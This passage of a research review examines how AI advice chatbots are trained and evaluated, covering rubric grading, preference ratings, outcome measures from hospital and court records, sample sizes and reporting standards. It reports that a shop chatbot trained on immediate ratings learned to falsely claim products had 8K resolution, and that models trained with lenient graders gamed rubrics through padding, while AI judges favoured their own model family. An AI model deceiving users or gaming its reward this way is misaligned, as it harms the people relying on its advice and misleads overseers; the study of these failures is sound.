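| An AI judge's overall score, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with rubrics worked better than training with a single overall score, and an AI given a good reference answer wrote rubrics as useful as the physicians' own. Expert knowledge still mattered, but it could come from the reference answer instead of the criteria. Training gave the same score, 37.2%, with or without criteria that penalised mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that an AI writing a rubric has trouble anticipating the mistakes a model will make.

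None of these comparisons involved lay preferences. The medical scores also come from a rubric test, and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the main evaluations, so a model that had learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly would do better on both. The best evidence outside the rubric is a multiple-choice science exam, GPQA-Diamond, on which training with rubrics gave scores up to 7% higher than training on the AI judge's overall score. That is a relative gain, equal to about 2.5 percentage points from a score of 35%, for example. It shows that rubric training can improve more than the rubric score, at least in science, but the exam didn't test advice.

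Lyu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on their own rubrics and tested it on rubrics written by different physicians. Its score on the hardest part of HealthBench rose from 5.2% to 22.9%, slightly above GPT-5.1 Instant's 20.8%. This is a better test than scoring a model on the criteria it was trained on, though both sets of rubrics share a style. By contrast, a pilot model fine-tuned on good answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions improved on those questions but not on the other 2,000.

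Reusing the training rubric for the final evaluation is a more obvious problem. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) used a 21-item rubric both to steer the system's development and to structure the blinded comparison with human audiologists. The researchers acknowledge that blinding does not remove this circularity. The raters did not know which answers came from the AI, but they were scoring the behaviours that the developers had built into it.

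### Long answers and lenient graders

Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2025 rubric experiment, looked for gains that were not real. They trained the same small model on 12,519 medical questions with two graders. The cheaper grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria, compared with 92.1% for GPT-OSS-120B.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. At the first check, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the points the model had newly won, and by the end it rejected 65%. With the stronger grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked partway through training, then lost a quarter of its gain.

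The weak grader often gave full marks to answers that met only half of a criterion or were just on the right topic. For example, if a criterion required an answer to tell Ruth to go to hospital and explain why waiting is dangerous, a lenient grader might accept "see a doctor if you are worried". The stronger grader made these mistakes about one-seventh as often.

Better grading solved only part of the problem. When the three panel models used the rubric to compare the model trained with the strong grader against the original, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

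Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is that the criteria mostly reward answers for what they include. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for containing something and 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. In HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Even Ruth's rubric, which heavily penalizes false reassurance, gives 18 of its 26 points for things to include. An expert can easily list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer could mislead.

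This evidence is correlational and comes from one training run for each setting. AI models wrote the rubrics, and no doctor or lay person judged the answers without a rubric. But AI judges are known to favour long answers, a bias that *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in its model of how such training goes wrong. When these judges prefer the shorter answers, the longer ones have probably become worse.

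Length probably also affects comparisons between chatbots and doctors. The Decoder reports that unaided doctors' answers scored lowest in OpenAI's first HealthBench comparison, and a busy doctor who answers in three sentences will miss many of the points awarded for including particular information. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor with 525 questions from clinicians, adjusts scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026), and at least three physicians reviewed each example (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI still found GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

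Thorough answers can be harder for lay users to use, and these tests don't measure that. The Oxford participants already struggled to choose among the conditions a chatbot suggested, and training on a rubric with points for every relevant condition would make that list longer. The model that Nagar and colleagues trained, which advises hospital doctors, wrote about 8,300 characters per answer, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. Ruth would not read that much with a headache. She might also want to know what the ambulance will cost, which an expert writing criteria for a headache may not think to include. Her rubric has 3 points for plain language, but the grader awards them without asking her whether she understood.

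*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model can't learn to satisfy a fixed list. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that rubrics catch invented medical facts mainly when a criterion specifies which fact to check, and that vaguer rubrics depend more on the grader's own ability. A criterion such as "says that a sudden severe headache can mean bleeding" would therefore work better than "is medically accurate".

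A rubric doesn't make an AI grader neutral either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked eight answers to medical questions, and they placed answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. Their bias towards their own model was about the same with a rubric (1.22 positions) as without one (1.26). A company that grades its chatbot with its own model may be rewarding that model's style, so it should use at least one grader from a competitor.

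### Combining the signals

Adding the two rewards together at equal weight still favors B, the reassuring answer, in Ruth's case, because B's preference reward is 0.85 higher than A's while A's rubric score is only 0.72 higher than B's. A wins only if the developer multiplies the preference reward by less than about 0.85. The two scales have no common unit, so no weight is right in principle, and a weight that works for headaches may fail for chest pain.

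A safer design would first use the rubric to exclude answers that miss an essential criterion, such as sending Ruth to emergency care, and then use lay preferences to choose among the rest. Preferences would decide tone, order and length, which users can judge for themselves. The design depends on the quality of the rubric's criteria, and none of the researchers discussed here has tested it with lay users.

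Lyu and colleagues combined lay preferences and expert judgment in a different order. They started with pairs of answers that users had compared, had physicians choose the better answer in each pair, and wrote rubrics to explain the physicians' choices. From these they distilled 119 general principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. The sorting matters because a worried parent and a nurse need different answers.

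Some parts of an answer need neither preferences nor rubrics, because a program can check them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews research in which combining checkable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. The written cases that researchers use to test decisions come with an agreed level of care, so a developer could reward a model directly for recommending that level. This would also limit padding, because extra text would not increase that part of the reward.

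### Judging advice after seeing its consequences

In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues have people rate an answer after seeing a simulated outcome, rather than right after reading it. They argue that a rater who has just read some advice has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the prediction. A chatbot can therefore get a high rating by raising the rater's hopes. This doesn't work if the rater first sees a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims.

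They tested this in an imaginary shop. A customer needs, for instance, a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the specifications. If the customer buys a product that meets the need, the benefit is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best result is 1. Buying one that doesn't meet the need scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the ratings for training. When the customer gave ratings straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when they didn't.

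The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, both versions of the 2024 model Llama-3-8B.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

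People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots hardly differed, yet one chatbot left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues found that these ratings were correlated with how well people did when the chatbot had been trained on later ratings, but found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. How well ratings reflect the quality of advice can therefore depend on how the developer trained the chatbot, and a company that trains on ratings may make them useless for judging that quality.

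The shop is an easy case, because a customer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. With Ruth, the same method could make the ratings worse. Suppose that one in ten headaches like hers is caused by a bleed, and raters compare A and B after seeing one simulated outcome for each. In nine cases out of ten, B's patient sleeps well and A's patient spends a night in hospital unnecessarily. If raters prefer B in those nine and A in the tenth, the preference formula gives B an advantage of ln 9, or about 2.2, more than twice the 0.85 it had before. This is because the formula depends only on how often each answer wins, not on how bad the outcome is when it loses. To correct for this, raters would need to see the whole range of outcomes with their probabilities, or score how bad each outcome is.

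A simulation can also be wrong about medicine. Nagar and colleagues avoid that by using real hospital records. They show the model each patient's record up to some point and have another AI write a rubric from what the doctors did next. Their model scored 84.9% on test cases built this way, against 77.8% for GPT-5, although part of that lead comes from longer, more complete answers.

The rubric rewards agreement with doctors whose patients did well, rather than good outcomes themselves. The researchers left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so the model never learns from care that went badly. The records also cover only people who went to hospital. If Ruth took B's advice and stayed at home, there would be no hospital record to train on.

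## Which outcomes could studies of AI advice feasibly collect?

Hospitals, courts and banks already record much of what happens to people after they take advice. Researchers could find out most of the rest with short questionnaires, but they seldom use either source. Of the 286 health studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 64.3% judged the chatbots' output and 44.4% used people's own reports. Only seven (2.4%) documented how people used chatbots without direction from a researcher.

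The table lists possible measures, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Measure | Delay | Cost | Who holds the data | What can bias it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding | Minutes | Low | Researchers | The questions may prompt better answers |
| Decision against a reference answer | Minutes | Low, once experts agree the answers | Researchers | Nothing real is at stake |
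| What the person did | 2 to 4 weeks | Low | Participants | Memory, wishful answers, dropout |
| Second rating, once the result is known | Weeks to months | Low | Participants | Good or bad luck, dropout |
| Symptom scales | Weeks to months | Moderate | Participants | Hope of improvement, dropout |
| Court dockets | Months to over a year | Moderate | Courts | Private deals leave no trace |
| Linked health records | Weeks to a year | High | Hospitals, insurers, health services | Who consents, care given elsewhere |
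| Account records | Months to years | High | Banks, brokers, credit bureaus | Market luck, accounts held elsewhere |

### What researchers can ask

A test of understanding would add only a few minutes to a rating study. After Ruth closes the chat, researchers could ask her what she should do and how soon, and someone who doesn't know which tool she used could mark her reply. Wang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which lay people understood pathology reports better with GPT-4's explanations than with the original wording. The control group has to take the same test, because asking how soon to act can itself make people think about urgency.

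To find out what people with real problems did, researchers have to contact them again. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants for two to three weeks, so a follow-up can keep most participants. But they asked whether people had followed the chatbot's advice, and well over half of those who had only discussed hobbies said yes. It would be better to ask whether a participant phoned a doctor, and on which day, because researchers can check some of those answers against records.

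The same follow-up can ask users to rate the advice again. Ruth might give five stars to advice to rest, then withdraw them after a night in intensive care. But luck can distort these later ratings, both in studies and when developers train models on them, so researchers also need an expert to judge whether the advice was right given what Ruth had told the chatbot.

Symptom scales suit long-lasting problems such as depression better than emergencies. Researchers can combine them with app data. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial run in 2024, participants logged their meals daily in MyFitnessPal, a diet app, and completed a weekly questionnaire about their emotions. The chatbot temporarily lost access to the meal data, and the researchers could not prevent this because another company held the data.

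### Hospital records

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest example of linking chatbot use to medical records. The researchers ran a month-long experiment in summer 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. When a patient booked online with one of 117 physicians, the booking system randomly determined whether to send a link to a chatbot. Each link belonged to one appointment, so the researchers could match conversations to medical records. They analysed 11,666 visits. Patients used the chatbot before 17.1% of the visits for which they had received a link.

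The chatbot usually warned about the risks of medicines but recommended tests freely, and doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. Offering the chatbot lowered the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Patients offered the chatbot were also 1.2 points less likely to return within two weeks, although that difference was only marginally significant. Three to six months later, the researchers checked the records again without having to contact anyone. The difference in prescriptions had disappeared, but patients who had been offered the chatbot were still slightly more likely to have tests.

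Records cover people who ignore questionnaires, but they don't show whether a change was good. Fewer antibiotic prescriptions may be an improvement in a country where doctors overprescribe them, but may harm patients who needed the drugs. Patients who didn't return may have recovered, given up or gone to a different hospital.

The records also differed from the questionnaire. Among patients who replied, 84.5% of those offered the chatbot intended to follow their doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of the others. Yet the records showed that the two groups were about equally likely to buy the medicines and complete the tests that doctors had ordered. The questionnaire alone would have suggested that the chatbot made patients less willing to follow their doctors' advice. Only 13% of patients replied, and the rate was lower among those offered the chatbot, so the difference in intentions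 may partly reflect who answered.

Other hospital trials could add the same follow-up, including PreA, whose researchers collected nothing on return visits.

### Court dockets

A docket is a court's log of what happens in a case. The Los Angeles eviction trial, *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, takes five main outcomes from it:

- whether the tenant files an answer, the formal reply to the landlord's claim
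- whether the case ends in a default judgment, which a landlord can win when the tenant does not respond
- whether the case is dismissed
- whether the tenant gets a lawyer
- whether the court issues a writ of possession, which allows the eviction to go ahead

A tenant who files an answer has taken part in the case but may still lose, and a case can be dismissed because the tenant paid or moved out, as well as because of a good defence. Rates of filing and default judgment leave plenty of room for improvement. In 2023, more than half of tenants in Los Angeles County eviction cases filed no answer and about a third of cases ended in default judgment, according to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. About 14% of tenants had lawyers, compared with nearly 92% of landlords.

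The trial tests a redesigned court notice, links to case documents and to an online filing tool, and text-message reminders, but not a chatbot. The last digit of the case number decides which combination a tenant receives, giving ten groups of about 2,000 cases. In August 2026, Stanford described the trial as under way and said the team would evaluate AI tools separately, including one that helps court staff find legal errors before they enter default judgments. The trial runs until December 2027, and neither the registration nor Stanford's account includes results.

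Researchers could test a legal chatbot with the same five outcomes, but they should also record how much the tenant ends up owing. In the Arizona study, self-help materials left tenants owing more, which none of the five would show. The Los Angeles researchers list damages only as a secondary outcome, which they will measure if they can link the data for each case. They also hope to use credit scores and mobile phone locations to find out whether tenants' finances and housing became more stable.

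### Account records

Banks, brokers and pension providers hold data on the outcomes of financial advice. Investment returns are a poor measure over a short period, because luck affects them more than advice does. If annual returns varied between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, researchers would need about 3,500 people in each group and a full year of data to detect an improvement of one point.

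Fees, diversification and expensive debt would be better measures, because a person can change them within days and they depend less on the market. But a broker sees only its own accounts, so someone who appears to have put everything into one share may have a well-diversified pension elsewhere.

### Collecting a rating and an outcome from the same person

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) at Google came close to measuring users' ratings, the quality of the advice and its consequences in one study. Between November 2025 and May 2026, they randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to an ordinary chatbot or to one of two versions designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users rated how prepared and satisfied they felt, and three doctors who did not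 know the study's design scored 272 of the completed conversations. Fourteen days later, the researchers asked users whether they had seen a doctor and whether the visit had matched their expectations.

Users and doctors both favoured the versions designed for the task. After using these versions, 73.8% of people felt prepared, compared with 57.0% after using the ordinary chatbot. Doctors rated 67.2% of conversations with these versions comprehensive, compared with 50.6% for the ordinary chatbot. But when the researchers compared individual conversations, no rating by users correlated significantly with any score from the doctors. User ratings may help to choose between two chatbots but be a poor guide to whether a particular answer was good.

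Tan and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their conclusion that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality, because they tested whether correlations exceeded 0.30, not whether they exceeded zero. Even if users had rated all 272 conversations, an observed correlation would have needed to reach roughly 0.4 to pass that test. Doctors also rated more than 90% of conversations safe, so users had few unsafe ones to notice.

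The study lost most of its participants before the outcome stage. Of 5,960 people randomised, 1,656 started a chat and 802 had usable conversations. Those 802 people had 866 conversations and rated 460 of them. The researchers received only 95 replies at 14 days, 59 of them from people who had seen a doctor.

A study of people like Ruth could use the same steps and lose fewer participants. Before the chat, she would agree to take part and, separately, to let researchers see her medical records. The researchers would store her conversation and the model's version under a study number. Right after the chat, she would rate the answer, restate the advice and choose what care to seek. Doctors who couldn't see her rating would judge the advice. Three weeks later, she would report what she did and rate the answer again. After three months, the researchers would look up hospital visits for everyone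 who consented, including people who had stopped replying.

Such data could still mislead, because researchers cannot randomly assign people's ratings. People with minor illnesses may both like the advice and recover, whatever the advice was. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing people whose cases doctors had judged equally urgent at the start. They could also randomly assign people to two versions of the chatbot and check whether the version users rated higher led to better decisions.

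This part of the study would need only about 190 people to detect a correlation of 0.2 between ratings and an outcome measured on a scale, or about 780 to detect a correlation of 0.1. Wrong answers are harder to collect, because researchers can't deliberately put dangerous errors in advice to real patients. If a chatbot made mistakes in 5% of its answers, 2,000 conversations would contain about 100 wrong answers, enough to detect a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations between ratings of right and wrong answers.

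### How many people a study needs

Studies of rare outcomes need far more people. Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in each group, the number needed per group is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

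The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. In the Oxford experiment, people chose the right level of care 43% of the time. To detect an improvement to 50%, researchers would need 7.85 × (0.2451 + 0.25) / 0.0049, or about 790 people per group. If chatbot use cut the rate of a serious event from 2% to 1.5%, they would need about 10,800 people per group to detect the change. The formula also roughly reproduces the Los Angeles plan, in which 2,000 cases per group can detect a rise of 4.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 40%, in the share of cases where an answer is filed.

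These numbers assume that everyone in one group uses the chatbot and nobody in the other does. Outside a laboratory, researchers can usually only invite people to use it. If the invitation raises use by 30 percentage points, a true seven-point improvement among users shrinks to 2.1 points between the groups. The number needed depends on the square of that difference, so it grows about elevenfold, since 1/0.3² is 11.1. (The rare event needs slightly more.)

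| Effect of using the chatbot | Everyone assigned uses it | Invitation raises use by 30 points | Invitation raises use by 17 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right level of care, 43% to 50% | 790 per group | 8,800 | 27,000 |
| Answer filed in court, 40% to 44.3% | 2,100 | 23,000 | 70,000 |
| Serious event, 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 130,000 | 410,000 |

The Sichuan trial corresponds to the last column, with use rising by 17 points. With 5,800 visits per group, it could reliably detect only changes of about 1.9 points or more in return visits, so a fall of 1.2 points was likely to be uncertain.

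To estimate the effect on people who used the chatbot, Chen and colleagues in effect divided the effect of the invitation by the rise in use. For prescriptions, 4.6 divided by 0.17 gives a fall of about 27 points. This calculation assumes that the invitation had no effect on people who ignored it. The estimate also applies only to the kind of people who accept, who in Sichuan were more likely to be young, male, employed and visiting the hospital for the first time.

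Developers could avoid much of this cost by randomly assigning one of two versions of a chatbot to people who had already opened it. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health each week, and one in 10,000 of them would be enough for two groups of 10,800. Such a trial would show which version is safer, but not whether using either version is better than not using a chatbot.

### Consent, privacy and dropout

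Some study participants do not let researchers link their answers to records. Knies and Burton (2014), in *Analysis of four studies in a comparative framework*, found that consent to link health records ranged from 40.5% to 94% in four long-running British studies and was higher in those more focused on health. In the study with the highest rate, one of the 2,229 people seen by a research nurse or at a clinic refused access, while 64.1% of those who answered only by post consented.

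Online studies may get a smaller share of participants to agree to record linkage. Jäckle, Burton and colleagues cite a survey in which 67% of people interviewed face to face agreed to link their answers to administrative records, compared with 48% of those who answered on the web. At 48%, researchers who need 10,800 linked records per group would have to recruit 22,500 people per group.

People who consent to record linkage may also differ from those who refuse. Knies, Burton and Sala (2012), in *Consenting to health record linkage*, found no bias by health or income in one of these studies, but recent users of GP services were under-represented among those who consented. A study of whether chatbots change visits to the doctor would therefore miss some of the people who visit most.

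Dropout causes a similar problem when it depends on the outcome. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chatbot users come to harm, and 60% of the unharmed users answer the follow-up but only 30% of the harmed users do. The researchers would receive 570 replies, 30 of them from harmed users, and would report a rate of 5.3% instead of 10%. Long gaps before the follow-up make this more likely. Zhang and colleagues heard from only 37.1% of their Character.AI users about a year later. They corrected statistically for the missing people, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

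Court outcomes avoid both problems, because the docket covers every case. Chat logs don't, and they are also more sensitive, since people mention relatives, debts and illnesses they would not tell an employer. Researchers could have a separate organisation match names between the logs and the docket, and give the team studying outcomes only study numbers and scores. In a legal study, they would also need to check in advance whether a landlord could obtain a tenant's conversations through the courts.

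### Emergencies and fair comparisons

In a trial with real patients, researchers can't let anyone follow advice they know is dangerous. Luettgau and colleagues had licensed clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors grade sample replies, then trained a small model on those grades to screen every chatbot reply. In tests, the model correctly classified 96% of replies as safe or harmful. The system replaced any reply the model flagged. The researchers also gave participants information about mental health support, and chose to study single conversations in the general population instead of people in crisis.

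A safety filter prevents some of the harm that the study is meant to measure. Researchers should therefore record each blocked reply, count it as an error and report how often replies were blocked. They should also screen people before the chat and immediately tell anyone with Ruth's symptoms, whichever group they are in, that they need an ambulance. Screening will keep the most dangerous cases mostly out of trials, so evidence about them will have to come from written cases and records of ordinary use.

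Withholding a chatbot raises fewer ethical problems if the control group can use whatever it normally would, because nobody loses access to help. The comparison then also reflects the choice people face in practice. But some controls will use ChatGPT on their own or read an AI summary above their search results. Researchers need to ask what each person used, because heavy AI use in the control group shrinks the difference between the groups and makes it hard to tell whether the chatbot is useful.

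### Reporting, and models that go out of date

A trial that takes two years may end up testing a model that is no longer in use. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 publications and found that only 2.5% had a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Among randomised trials that named a model, the median model was 21 months old at publication, and 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued.

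They argue that slow trials are not the main reason, because trials of model families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study. Only 22 trials support that comparison, though. They recommend choosing the newest model when registering a trial and letting researchers replace it later. Changing the model midway doesn't invalidate the comparison if both groups are recruited throughout, but the result becomes an average over several models. Researchers would have to record which version each person used. Half of the randomised trials that named a model did not identify the version well enough to determine what they had tested.

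CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, asks for this information. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, developed it with 531 advisers and a panel of 48 experts. Its 12 items and 39 subitems ask researchers to report:

- the model's name, version and release date, and how they gained access to it
- the prompts, the dates and places of use, and all of the chatbot's replies
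- the reference standard for a correct answer, who judged the replies, and whether those judges knew which chatbot they were judging
- how they chose the sample size, and how they checked for harmful or misleading replies

CHART does not apply to randomised trials or to studies that follow patients over time. Until the planned extensions appear, Huo and colleagues advise researchers to use it alongside CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials, or STROBE, its equivalent for observational studies. None of CHART's 39 subitems covers what users understood, decided or did after reading a reply, so a study can satisfy them all without measuring any of the outcomes in this section's first table.
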